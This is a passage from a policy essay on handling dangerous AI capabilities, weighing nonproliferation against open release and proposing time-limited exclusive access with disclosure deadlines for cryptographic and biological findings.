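The argument holds for a true black ball, and an easily made pandemic virus might be one, but it doesn't justify treating every dangerous ability that way. Surveillance on this scale would give the people running it the power that a captor wants. It is therefore justified only if the harm from the ability would exceed the harm of a permanent dictatorship multiplied by the chance that the surveillance leads to one. Flaws in web browsers do far less harm than that.

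In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that the cost of matching a new AI ability falls quickly after the first developer reaches it. Trying to keep the ability from everyone else will therefore, in her view, fail or require very intrusive controls. She calls the interval before it spreads an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to build defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

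This fits cyber offence well, and it is what the signatories of the August letter asked for. But the buffer may be too short. Open models trail closed ones by months, whereas Britain has allowed four more years to upgrade its most important encryption. If the code-breaking ability spreads as fast as other abilities have, many organisations won't be ready. They have to start preparing before a model has the ability, when it is hardest to persuade anyone to pay for the work.

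Toner's approach also does not specify who uses the ability during the buffer. A company could spend six months helping hospitals repair their systems while its chief executive used the same model to hack into a ministry. The delay protects against both misuse and capture only if several independent groups have access from the beginning.

Advocates of open release want to end that period of privilege sooner. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power among those who kept access. Toh and Jain oppose publishing frontier weights but accept that open models also let people adapt AI to neglected languages, audit it independently and rely less on a few companies.

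Howard's argument holds for strategic advice and most everyday abilities, but it is much weaker where attackers can act faster than defenders, as with biology or a new attack on encryption, because equal access doesn't produce equal strength there. Even Castro, who wants cryptographic research to stay open, combines openness with responsible disclosure, in which researchers warn the people affected before they publish.

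### Restrictions that expire

A restriction with an end date could combine delay with eventual openness, as disclosure deadlines do in software security. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used programs, normally gives the supplier 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline stops the supplier from ignoring the problem indefinitely.

A similar schedule for a cryptographic weakness might have four steps:

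1. On the first day, the company tells the government and a body outside the executive, such as a congressional committee with members from both parties.
2. Within 30 days, independent cryptographers check the finding under an agreement not to reveal it.
3. After 90 days, the company names the affected algorithms.
4. After two years, it publishes the method, unless a judge grants a short extension and publishes as much of the reasoning as possible.

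The default matters more than the exact dates. Officials have to go to court to keep the secret, and if they do nothing, it comes out. The company could make the last step harder to block by encrypting the method and splitting the key among holders in several countries, with instructions to release their parts on the set date.

Letting exclusive access expire would also give a captor less time. If a single holder has a 20% chance of capture over a year, and the risk builds up steadily, limiting exclusive access to three months cuts the chance to about 5%. But a group that knew the deadline might act sooner, which would make the real reduction smaller.

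Renewals could become routine, because a judge who hears only from the NSA will find it hard to refuse an extension. The independent cryptographers should therefore be able to give evidence. An extension would be right if an attack turned out to be worse than expected or the upgrades were running late.

Automatic publication is a bad idea for biology, because nobody can promise that a defence against a new virus will exist in two years. In biology, the deadline should end one group's exclusive control without making the ability public. If a laboratory still had sole use of a dangerous model after 90 days, a second institution in another country would get access, or at least the right to inspect every use.

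A captor might need only a few weeks with the very fast systems Forethought has in mind, and no deadline helps against someone that quick. A second party has to have abilities like that from the first day.
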